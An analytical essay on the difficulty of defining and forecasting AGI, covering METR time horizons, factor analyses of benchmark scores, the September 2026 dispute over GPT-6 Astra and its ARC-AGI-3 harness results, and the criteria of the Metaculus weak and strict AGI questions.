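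Aguilera Briones argues that "intelligence", and so "general intelligence", has several of the features Gallie listed. The concept expresses approval, has many parts, and remains open to revision as new cases turn up. Rival users also know that others dispute it and make use of the dispute. He leaves open whether AGI meets all of Gallie's conditions, especially the requirement that rivals all acknowledge the same original exemplar. Human beings are an obvious candidate, though the rivals would disagree about which humans and which of their abilities.

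From this partial fit he predicts that evidence about what machines can do won't end the disagreement by itself. The dispute over GPT-6 Astra is consistent with that prediction, but also with ordinary vagueness about a borderline case. On the cluster view, people should agree once some system is far past every reasonable threshold. If they still disagreed about a machine that could do everything people do, both intellectual and physical, Gallie's explanation would be much more plausible.

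A concept can be both value-laden and measurable. Poverty is bad by definition, and people dispute how little money counts as poor, but governments publish poverty lines anyway. A critic who thinks a line is too low can still learn something from the number of people below it. In forecasting, too, someone has to choose a definition and admit that it is a choice. Aguilera Briones wants institutions to record who wrote a definition, who gains from it, who certifies that a system meets it and who may revise it, because whoever sets the definition also determines when people can announce AGI.

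Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*, go further and want researchers to give up AGI as a goal. One of the six traps they describe is an illusion of consensus. Forecasting can also create this illusion, because a median date from hundreds of people looks like agreement about an event even if half of them skimmed the criteria and forecast their own idea of AGI.

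### Whether arrival would matter

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make an argument that would hold even if someone found a perfect definition of AGI. In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they ask why, if AGI is so momentous, it wouldn't be obvious when somebody had built it. They argue that no capability threshold will bring sudden effects, and that a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give businesses, developers and policymakers nothing to act on. According to a summary by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), a Harvard research centre with which both are affiliated, they believe AI's effects will depend on long-term diffusion.

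*AI as Normal Technology* uses "diffusion" to mean the spread of a technology through an economy. In slides for the paper, Narayanan divides the process into stages. Researchers first develop a method, such as large language models. Companies then build products from it, such as a code editor, and early users try them, perhaps by making simple apps. Finally, people and organisations adapt, and software might become extremely personalised. A test of the model measures only the first stage.

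Their challenge about obviousness is the weaker part of the argument, because the Industrial Revolution was momentous even though nobody could have named the day it began. Their point about diffusion is stronger. It implies that an employer couldn't work out when to expect changes from even a correct date for AGI. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objects, in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, that Narayanan himself expects company heads to leave many big decisions to AI in the not-too-distant future, and that such systems would be AGI or close to it. If the critic is right, the two sides disagree less about what machines will be able to do than about what to call it and how fast society will change.

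### METR's time horizon

People who give up forecasting AGI usually forecast separate measured quantities instead. One of the best known is the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

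A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the system completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, that a computer could score. One of the shortest, picking out a shell script from four file names, takes a person about three seconds. One of the longer ones, rewriting a financial testing tool to run much faster on a graphics chip, takes about eight hours. The researchers timed skilled people on most of the tasks, in more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. They then ran 13 AI models on the tasks and recorded how often each succeeded.

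Success usually becomes less likely as tasks get longer, so they fitted a falling S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to each model's results. One way to write it is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t = h, t/h is 1, so p is 50% whatever b is. With a horizon of 5 hours and b = 0.86, a model has an 80% chance on a one-hour task, 50% on a five-hour task and 20% on a 25-hour task. Kwa and colleagues found about the same fivefold gap between the 80% and 50% horizons.

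A five-hour horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take humans. The model itself may finish them in minutes.

In March 2025 the leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the newer pace held, the horizon would reach 167 hours, a working month, in under ten months, compared with about a year and a half at the older pace.

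The title of the November report also warns that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". One reason is that long tasks are expensive. Timing two specialists on each of 50 tasks of 32 hours would take 3,200 hours and easily cost more than a million dollars, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on LessWrong. METR's January update, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but people had been timed on only five of them, and METR estimated the times for the rest. The top of the curve also becomes a guess when models succeed at nearly every task. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

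Some important work can't be scored automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on test design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

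### What happens when the ruler changes

The answer to a forecasting question about a measured quantity can depend on which version of the measurement is used. METR's January update to its task suite raised the number of tasks to 228 and corrected some existing ones. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. A question that asked whether GPT-5 had a horizon of at least three hours would have resolved "no" on the old tasks and "yes" on the new ones, though GPT-5 had not changed. The doubling time since 2023 also fell, from 165 days to 131.

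A question that names one version of METR's task set may eventually lack the results needed to resolve it, because models come to pass nearly all of a fixed set of tasks and METR may stop running it. For its update, METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. If the question instead uses METR's latest figure, its meaning may change before it closes.

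In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the best time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40. By early March Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and she wrote that her software forecasts already felt much too conservative. Yet the 27 hours that METR reported in November is close to her median. Progress may have slowed, or 27 hours on harder tasks may reflect far more ability than 27 hours on the old ones would have. Still, she had reason to change her mind within two months because she had forecast something measurable, which a forecast of "AGI" can't easily offer.

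The growth rate of METR's time horizon is less sensitive to errors in the human timings than the horizon itself. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in those timings, including failed attempts, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the timings as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. It also matters whom METR times, since outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on some of METR's own software problems as the people who maintained the code.

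Doublings of an AI system's time horizon do not all represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units the way a thermometer does, and that a benchmark may only rank models. This is a serious problem for reading an exponential curve as the speed of AI progress. It is a smaller problem for a question about when a model will first pass a named score, which only requires knowing whether a model's score is above or below that threshold.

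### Questions about the economy

Other forecasters ask about AI's effects instead of testing its abilities. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described transformative AI roughly as AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. In a 2020 report, Cotra made this easier to measure by looking for a roughly tenfold increase in the growth of the world economy, to 20 or 30% a year. At 30% a year the economy would double in under three years, compared with about 23 years at 3%.

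A collection of narrow systems could meet the definition, so it doesn't require general intelligence. A machine as capable as any person would not meet it if laws kept the machine out of most workplaces. Questions that use the definition could be resolved with the growth figures that national statistics offices already publish.

The main drawback of a question about economic growth is delay. Thomas Edison opened a power station in Manhattan in 1882, but American factories made their big productivity gains from electricity only in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned buildings around electric motors. If AI systems could do most office work by 2030 and companies took ten years to reorganise, the question would resolve around 2040. That would suit someone planning a pension fund but not a safety regulator, because a system could be dangerous long before its effects reached the national accounts.

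Questions about revenue or jobs can resolve sooner, but their answers also depend on things other than what AI can do. Suppose a company sells ten times as much AI work at a twentieth of the price. Its revenue halves even though its product is more widely used. Employment among programmers could fall because of a recession, or rise because cheaper software leads people to order more of it. The question writer can require that AI caused the change, but then the resolver has to judge whether it did.

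Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold that is met when AI progress runs at twice its fastest sustained earlier rate and this is plausibly due to AI automating research, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. In its filing to sell shares, the company said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, after reading a METR investigation of the company, thought that it already had. Informed people therefore disagreed about whether the threshold had been met, even though it refers to a rate of progress and not to AGI. Outsiders can't easily check, because Anthropic had METR redact the most compelling evidence, according to Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

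### Adding up the answers

Readers of a dozen narrow forecasts will still want an overall conclusion. Transformer describes people sharing METR's chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, which is roughly the question the chart was supposed to replace. Naam compares such extrapolations with data on real work inside AI companies. He converts scores on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, into time horizons. At 80% success, the best models of September 2026 have a converted horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times his central estimate of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's internal data. The conversion is rough, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, but a gap that large is hard to explain by the conversion alone.

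AI progress is uneven across the tests in an index, so the choice of tests also affects how fast the index rises. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports acceleration on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies can easily train models to improve. An index with more tests of that type would rise faster, just as the AGI Score would if it gave mathematics more weight.

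Defenders of narrow questions can reply that readers should combine the forecasts themselves. A platform could publish separate forecasts of software horizons, lasting memory, household robots and employment, and readers could use the ones that fit their own definition of AGI. A reader who thinks AGI must do physical work would include the robot forecast, while one who cares only about cognitive work would ignore it. The separate forecasts would remain useful if the popular definition changed, whereas a single AGI question would be tied to a definition people no longer used.

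The reply is good, but separate forecasts aren't enough to work out the chance that one system will have several abilities. Suppose forecasters give a 70% chance that some system will have month-long software horizons by 2030, and a 60% chance that it will have lasting memory. A reader whose definition requires both can't multiply the two to get 42%, because that assumes the abilities are independent. The two forecasts are compatible with any answer from 30% to 60%. With ten required abilities at 90% each, the answer could be anything from 0 to 90%.

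Platforms could fix this by asking forecasters about combinations of abilities, or about the chance of one ability given another. The number of combinations grows quickly, so platforms would have to choose which ones to ask about, bringing back some of the argument over definitions. Otherwise, readers would need to know how the abilities tend to go together. If whatever gives a system long horizons also gives it lasting memory, the reader's answer is close to 60%. If developers have to give up some of one to get the other, as Gopnik's trade-offs suggest they might, it is closer to 30%.

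## Whether abilities arrive together in AI systems

Researchers have started to use AI models' past test scores to study whether a system with long software horizons will also have lasting memory. They use the method that led psychologists to the g factor, but with AI models instead of people and benchmarks, the standard tests that developers run on their models, instead of IQ subtests. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes the analogy as "mathematical (rather than cognitive)". A common factor shows that some models do better than others on nearly everything, but it doesn't show why.

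### One factor and what is left over

Most of these studies report how much of the variation in scores a single combined score can account for. If K tests all correlate with one another at r, the share is

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

Five unrelated tests would give 20%, and five that correlated at 0.5 would give 60%.

David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute found a much higher figure in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks. Nineteen of the models had scores on the same five, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic problems, harder mathematics, short programs and graduate-level science. One component accounted for 90% of the variation in these scores, which is the share expected if every pair of tests correlated at about 0.88. Krakauer notes that the first component typically accounts for 40 to 60% in people. The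 second component accounted for 7% and separated the arithmetic problems and short programs from the harder mathematics and the science.

Studies of more models attribute less of the variance to a single factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found one factor that accounted for 75% of the variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76, so the factor accounted for at least 58% of the variation on each. The paper treats this partly as a weakness of the benchmarks, since ten tests that measure much the same thing provide little more information than one. Krakauer also cites a 2024 study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, in which the leading factor accounted for about 66% of the variance.

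*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from the research group Epoch AI, covers benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component explained about half of the variance, and all the main benchmarks had positive, fairly similar weights on it. The second component was high for models that were good at operating computers and doing office tasks but poor at visual puzzles and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The second component was only borderline statistically significant, but it fits Anthropic's emphasis on software agents.

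Other analysts disagree about the number of factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a study of 29 models that found three factors, for comprehension, reasoning and predicting text. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with predicting text, so models that scored higher on comprehension tended to score higher on the other two. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) supports a single general factor, but reports that tests with similar content, such as two sets of mathematics problems, were still linked after allowing for it. Models that did better on a common-sense test than the general factor predicted also tended to do worse than predicted on a test of avoiding popular falsehoods.

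The general factor may also be weakening. Krakauer divided the models by release date and repeated the analysis with four benchmarks. Among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation. Among four models released from September 2024 onwards, when companies began to sell models that reason at length before answering, it accounted for 64%. He interprets the drop as the appearance of a second factor, separating long reasoning from broad recall, but says the sample is too small to confirm this. Four models can also yield at most three components, so the first would account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random.

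### What a common factor can hide

These percentages are high partly because models improve over time. Imagine two companies that each release a model every year for three years. Company A's models score 30, 60 and 90 on coding and 20, 50 and 80 on mathematics. Company B's score 20, 50 and 80 on coding and 30, 60 and 90 on mathematics. Each year, the model that is better at coding is worse at mathematics. Yet across all six models the two scores correlate at 0.92, and one component accounts for 96% of the variation, because both companies improved.

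Across 15 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between tests in the same category and 0.68 between tests in different categories. Epoch AI warns that its data include models released years apart, which differ on almost any task, and that this raises the correlations. The correlations are therefore weaker evidence of a general ability than they seem.

Psychologists also have more independent test-takers. AI companies train their models on overlapping internet text, and they know which benchmarks customers will look at, so they can train for those. Krakauer's table has scores in only 42% of its cells, many of them from the developers' own reports. When Google released Gemini 3, it published a table of nineteen benchmarks on which the model led. Companies have less reason to publish scores on benchmarks where their models did badly, and the missing scores may be the ones that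 would weaken the general factor. Epoch AI filled its gaps with estimates from the five most similar models, which can also make the scores look more orderly than they are.

Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that two abilities reach a threshold together. Suppose the best models' scores for reasoning rise from 40 in 2023 to 60, 80 and 100 over the next three years, while their scores for memory rise from 10 to 20, 30 and 40. The correlation is 1, and one factor accounts for all the variation in both scores. But a question with a threshold of 80 would resolve in 2025 if it used the reasoning test and, if the trend continued, in 2030 if it used the memory test.

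Factor analysis cannot include an ability that every model lacks, because a test on which every model scores zero has no variation to explain. Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero for storing long-term memories, so a factor analysis of those two models would have to leave that ability out. Similarly, once most models score above 90% on a benchmark, it is of little use for distinguishing them. Factor analysis is therefore least informative about the most and least advanced abilities, which matter most for choosing a definition of AGI.

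### Uneven success at real work

Companies have begun to publish results from their own staff's work, which is closer than a benchmark to what many people mean by AGI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates how often its coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs, finish research tasks without human help. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

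Success differed more by type of task. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). A question about when agents will complete half of OpenAI's research tasks could therefore resolve years apart for different kinds of research. An overall figure would depend on how many tasks of each kind researchers delegated. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate. If they stopped delegating tasks that agents usually fail, the success rate would rise even if the agents had not improved.

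The gap between 79% and 25% doesn't prove that the two tasks need different abilities, because one may just be a harder test of the same ability. Finding one model that is better at monitoring and another that is better at serving code would be stronger evidence. Epoch AI's Claude component is weak evidence of this kind.

OpenAI's researchers also distinguished carrying out research from judging what is worth doing. In interviews they criticised agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). They said people had come up with the ideas they were asked about behind GPT-6 Astra, but that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The gap may be closing, and one researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in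 ideas.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from August 2026, also reports that open-ended research remains hard for the best agents. Its team calls the findings tentative and discloses that it is known for taking one side in the debate about superintelligence. At Anthropic, METR found that models' scores on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The Rundown AI notes, however, that such gains may not carry over to research with less clear goals.

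Benchmarks underrepresent messy work because a computer has to be able to mark the answers, and Naam argues that this favours clear-cut tasks. If he is right, the general factor in benchmark scores may mostly reflect ability at tasks with checkable answers, and ability at messy work may vary independently of it.

### GPT-6 Astra and the claims of September 2026

In the argument over GPT-6 Astra, people are applying an undefined term, AGI, to a system with uneven abilities. At a briefing on 3 September, Brockman said that people would probably look back and date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model. According to Information Age, he emphasised Astra's ability to operate a user's computer, filling in forms and working through spreadsheets. In an interview he added, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

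Huang's post followed on 6 September. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a post by the consultancy Forrester, reports that Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" while suggesting that it was "sort of" here. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

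Brockman was pointing to some of the model's best abilities and Walsh was predicting something about its worst, so both could be right. Brockman's claim might hold under a definition that averages abilities, while Walsh's would hold under one that requires every ability.

On 10 September AGI Society published its comparison of Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence. It lists OpenAI's reported scores of 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These percentages are not on a common scale, so the differences between them could come from the difficulty of the tests. For example, OpenAI's launch post reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym. Both test turning known software flaws into working attacks, so the gap doesn't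 show that Astra has mastered one ability and half-learned another.

Very few people could solve any of the Tier 4 problems, but a competent office worker can do many of the tasks in computer-use tests. By human standards, Astra's abilities are uneven, however its percentage scores are interpreted.

AGI Society's comparison relies on evidence from earlier GPT models for the Turing test and the Lovelace Test. To pass the Lovelace Test, a system must originate something its designers can't explain from its design. It's reasonable to guess that Astra would do at least as well as the earlier models, but this assumes that new models keep their predecessors' abilities, which is part of what is in dispute.

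Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations that describe flowing liquids and gases. An internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra then formalised and checked it. AGI Society uses this case to warn that abilities spread across several systems are not necessarily abilities of one. This matters for resolution because the stricter Metaculus question requires a single unified system. A company could have one model that proves theorems, another that remembers its users and a third that controls a robot, and still not meet that requirement.

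Other proposals have no direct results. OpenAI evaluated Astra on reasoning, browsing, software, cybersecurity, science and professional tasks, all of which take place on a computer. Those scores don't measure performance on the coffee test, which would require connecting the model to a robot. OpenAI's announcement also didn't include a score on GDPval, a set of economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026), the released results leave open whether Astra meets the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. Even a high GDPval score would only be partial evidence, since that definition covers most economically valuable work and GDPval includes only a sample of that work.

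### One model with two scores

The result Brockman publicised most was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract games without instructions. ARC Prize, which runs the test, says people can solve all the games. OpenAI highlighted a score of 99.9%, but ARC Prize also measured a score of 62.7%.

The two runs used different harnesses, the software that passes each state of a game to the model and sends back the model's next move. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. With the Provider Adapter, OpenAI's system also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations. The scores in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also depend on reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it answers.

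| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline figures come from different rows, since 62.7% is the best Standard result and 99.9% the best Adapter result. The harness alone changes the score by 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. Reasoning effort hardly affects the Adapter score, but the Standard score varies by 45 points across effort settings and is lower with a little reasoning than with none. Keeping the reasoning also saved money, as the Adapter runs cost $17,000 to $24,000 and the Standard runs $26,000 to $50,000.

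*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) overstates the software's role, because the same model chose every move in both runs and the Adapter gave it no rules or solutions. OpenAI had already shown that the same two settings, retained reasoning and compression, raised the score of its earlier model GPT-5.6. But deciding what to write down and working well from the notes is also an ability, one that people use every day. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

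A question on whether any AI system would score 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of September 2026 would have resolved "yes" with one harness and, at least for Astra, "no" with the other. ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels, which helps, but it revised five metrics after launch, according to Constantin. A careful question writer would name the harness, the set of games and the date on which the resolver should read the score.

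ARC Prize compared Astra's efficiency with that of about 500 members of the public. The baseline for each level was the median number of actions among the people who completed it. With the Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer on average. That is impressive, since ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines. Still, ARC Prize doesn't call Astra AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life, and ARC Prize had said at the test's launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

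### How well the record fits each view

If general intelligence is one capacity, models released at the same time should differ mainly in how much of it they have, and new tests should rank them in much the same order as old ones. Krakauer's eight models from 2023 and early 2024 fit this prediction very well. The Claude component and his four later models fit it less well, though both are thin evidence. The view is also consistent with Astra's uneven scores if the tests differ in difficulty, but it is hard to reconcile with a model that does research mathematics better than almost anyone and fails at things a child can do. Walsh predicts such failures, and if testers confirm them, how hard a task is for machines will differ greatly from how hard it is for people.

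The cluster view predicts that abilities will usually rise together and sometimes support one another, and that some systems will be hard to classify. Nearly all the evidence fits, including the dispute over Astra, but this is weak support because the view would fit almost as well whether the first factor explained 50% or 90% of the variance. Astra's lower ARC-AGI-3 score without its retained reasoning is more specific support, since losing one ability damaged another. However, software around the model restored the performance, so developers may be able to supply some abilities separately.

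People who think "general intelligence" refers to several things should expect the abilities to separate when developers pursue different goals. Anthropic's focus on software agents and the resulting Claude component are a small example. The median correlation of 0.68 between test categories is harder for them to explain, unless something other than a shared ability causes it.

Epoch AI describes two reasons why abilities could arrive together in AI systems. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers pay for all of them because customers want models that do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Epoch AI leans slightly towards the contingent one because Claude leads in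 agentic coding without being exceptional at mathematics, and because developers spend heavily on specialised training data.

If abilities arrive together only because companies fund them all, they would still form a cluster of Boyd's kind. Their budgets would be a real mechanism holding the cluster together, but one that could stop working quickly. If investors lost interest in household robots, progress on them could stall while other abilities kept improving. Similarly, a dog breed's traits stay together only as long as breeders keep selecting for them.

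To tell the two worlds apart, Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual test that developers have not trained for and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are unfamiliar by design, but ARC Prize publishes some of them, and outsiders don't know what OpenAI trained Astra on, so a high score is compatible with either world.

Whether the link between abilities is deep or contingent matters even to forecasters who agree about every score so far. If it is deep, the next large improvement in reasoning should also improve memory, judgement and computer skills, and a definition with ten requirements may be met soon after one with five. If it is contingent, the date a definition is met depends on the requirement that companies have least reason to fund.

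## Resolving by a fixed list of tests

A question writer who can't define general intelligence can still publish a list of tests and resolve the question when a system passes them. Forecasters can read the list before they forecast, anyone can check a published score against it, and nobody can change the standard later because a new model seems impressive or disappointing.

The events of September 2026 show the advantage of a fixed list. Brockman spoke of "the AGI era" on 3 September, and a day later AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a running record of public predictions, still listed "weakly general AI" as pending. AGI Society notes that when Huang wrote that AGI had arrived, Gary Marcus could answer by pointing to ten tasks he had published in 2024. But a fixed list can also contain a test that nobody wants to run, or one that turns out to matter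 little.

### The two Metaculus questions

Metaculus' question about the first "weakly general" AI system has been open since January 2020. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces an older wording, under which a single system must meet four criteria:

1. **Conversation.** It must reliably pass a Turing test as demanding as the one for the Loebner Prize's silver medal. The Loebner Prize was a yearly contest in which judges exchanged typed messages with programs and people. Its organisers reserved the silver medal for a program that judges could not tell from a person, and never awarded it.
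2. **Common sense.** It must score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the word "it" means the trophy. If "big" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase.
3. **Mathematics.** It must reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, using a paper from about 2015 to 2020. It sees only images of the pages, and its training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams.
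4. **Learning a game.** It must learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the normal controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be "unified", which excludes a set of specialised programs stitched together. It should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or name objects on the screen while it plays. The question resolves on either a demonstration or a "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system can do all this. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote.

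Metaculus originally titled this a question about artificial general intelligence itself, and the page's web address still contains the old title. Metaculus later changed the title but kept the same four tests. A reader who saw the original title could reasonably have thought the forecast was about something much bigger than passing those tests.

The stricter question opened in August 2020 and asks for the first "general" AI system. It also requires one unified system, with four harder tests:

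1. It must pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio, with judges who try to expose it.
2. It must control a robot well enough to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car from written instructions.
3. It must average at least 90% on a large set of exam-style questions from many subjects, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compiled.
4. It must solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, and only its first answer to each counts.

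Even a fixed list of tests can change. The older wording of the Metaculus question, which Manifold copied for its own market, also required at least 75% in every subject of the exam-style questions. That minimum had been removed by March 2026, according to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*. A system that averaged 93% but scored 60% in one subject would fail this test under the old wording and pass it under the new one. Manifold's market is supposed to resolve by the same criteria as Metaculus, which now conflicts with the 75% minimum in its own text.

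Both lists also leave more to judgement than they seem to. Someone has to decide what counts as "reliably" passing a Turing test, "satisfactorily" assembling a car, or a demonstration "sufficiently similar" to the one described. Under the strict question, a special committee can settle the matter by vote.

### Which tests AI systems have passed

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, counted three of the weak question's four tests as met, each by a different model, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026).

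| Test | Model Mollick credits | What someone could still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | GPT-4.5 | Whether the judges knew enough about AI |
| Winograd schemas | GPT-3 | Little |
| SAT mathematics | GPT-4 | How many SAT exams were in the training data |
| Montezuma's Revenge | None | |

If three models each pass one test, they don't satisfy a rule that requires a single system to pass every test. GPT-3, for instance, could not take an exam from images because it read only text. The single-system rule is probably a small obstacle by now, since newer models are better at both mathematics and language, and a current model would very likely pass both the Winograd and SAT tests.

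The Turing test is less clear. *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, a post on LessWrong, calls it the hardest of the four because it is the only one in which people are trying to make the system fail. Metaculus administrators have said that they read the criterion as requiring reasonably well-informed judges, who could look for a model's known weaknesses. A commenter on another forum post, *Is weakly general AI already possible*, pointed out that GPT-4 was bad at most board games, which a judge can test by typing moves. Newer models may play better, but commercial chatbots also have a handicap unrelated to ability, because companies train them to refuse some requests in a recognisable way and often to admit that they are machines. A company that wanted to pass the test might have to build a version it did not want to sell.

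The SAT condition may be impossible to check. Developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, where SAT papers are easy to find, and they seldom publish what they used. A high score from GPT-4 therefore doesn't establish that the model met the criterion. It is sensible to exclude a system that has memorised the answers. A question writer could do this by using an exam written after the model's training ended, but this question asks for a paper from around 2015 to 2020, which any current model could have seen.

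The remaining test is the game Montezuma's Revenge, which was hard for earlier learning programs because the player has to complete a long series of steps before scoring any points. In *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a blogger tried video games on Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser, and found that it struggled with spatial relationships. The blogger considers the weak question "resolved in spirit" since 2020, when GPT-3 could write and a program named Agent57 could play Atari games. But neither could do both, and the "unified" rule was written to exclude combining separate programs like this.

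GPT-6 Astra is a better candidate. ARC Prize found that it could work out nearly all the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 when it kept its reasoning between moves. Those games are turn-based, whereas Montezuma's Revenge needs good timing, so the result doesn't show that Astra would pass. But it suggests that the Atari test remains unpassed because nobody has run it, rather than because AI cannot pass it.

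Astra's results have less bearing on the strict question, because none of them involved controlling a robot.

### Why the medians moved

Metaculus' medians moved later during 2025 and then, in 2026, moved earlier again.

| Date of forecast | Weak question | Strict question |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 2026 | April 2030 |
| Late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
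| Late October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

When a user opened Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025*, the weak question's median was even earlier, 18 October 2025, a date that has already passed. One trader there bet against it, citing the Atari game and the requirement for a unified system.

Disappointing AI progress is a poor explanation for the move to later dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, AI researchers and the public had nearly all underestimated progress. He had forecast that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

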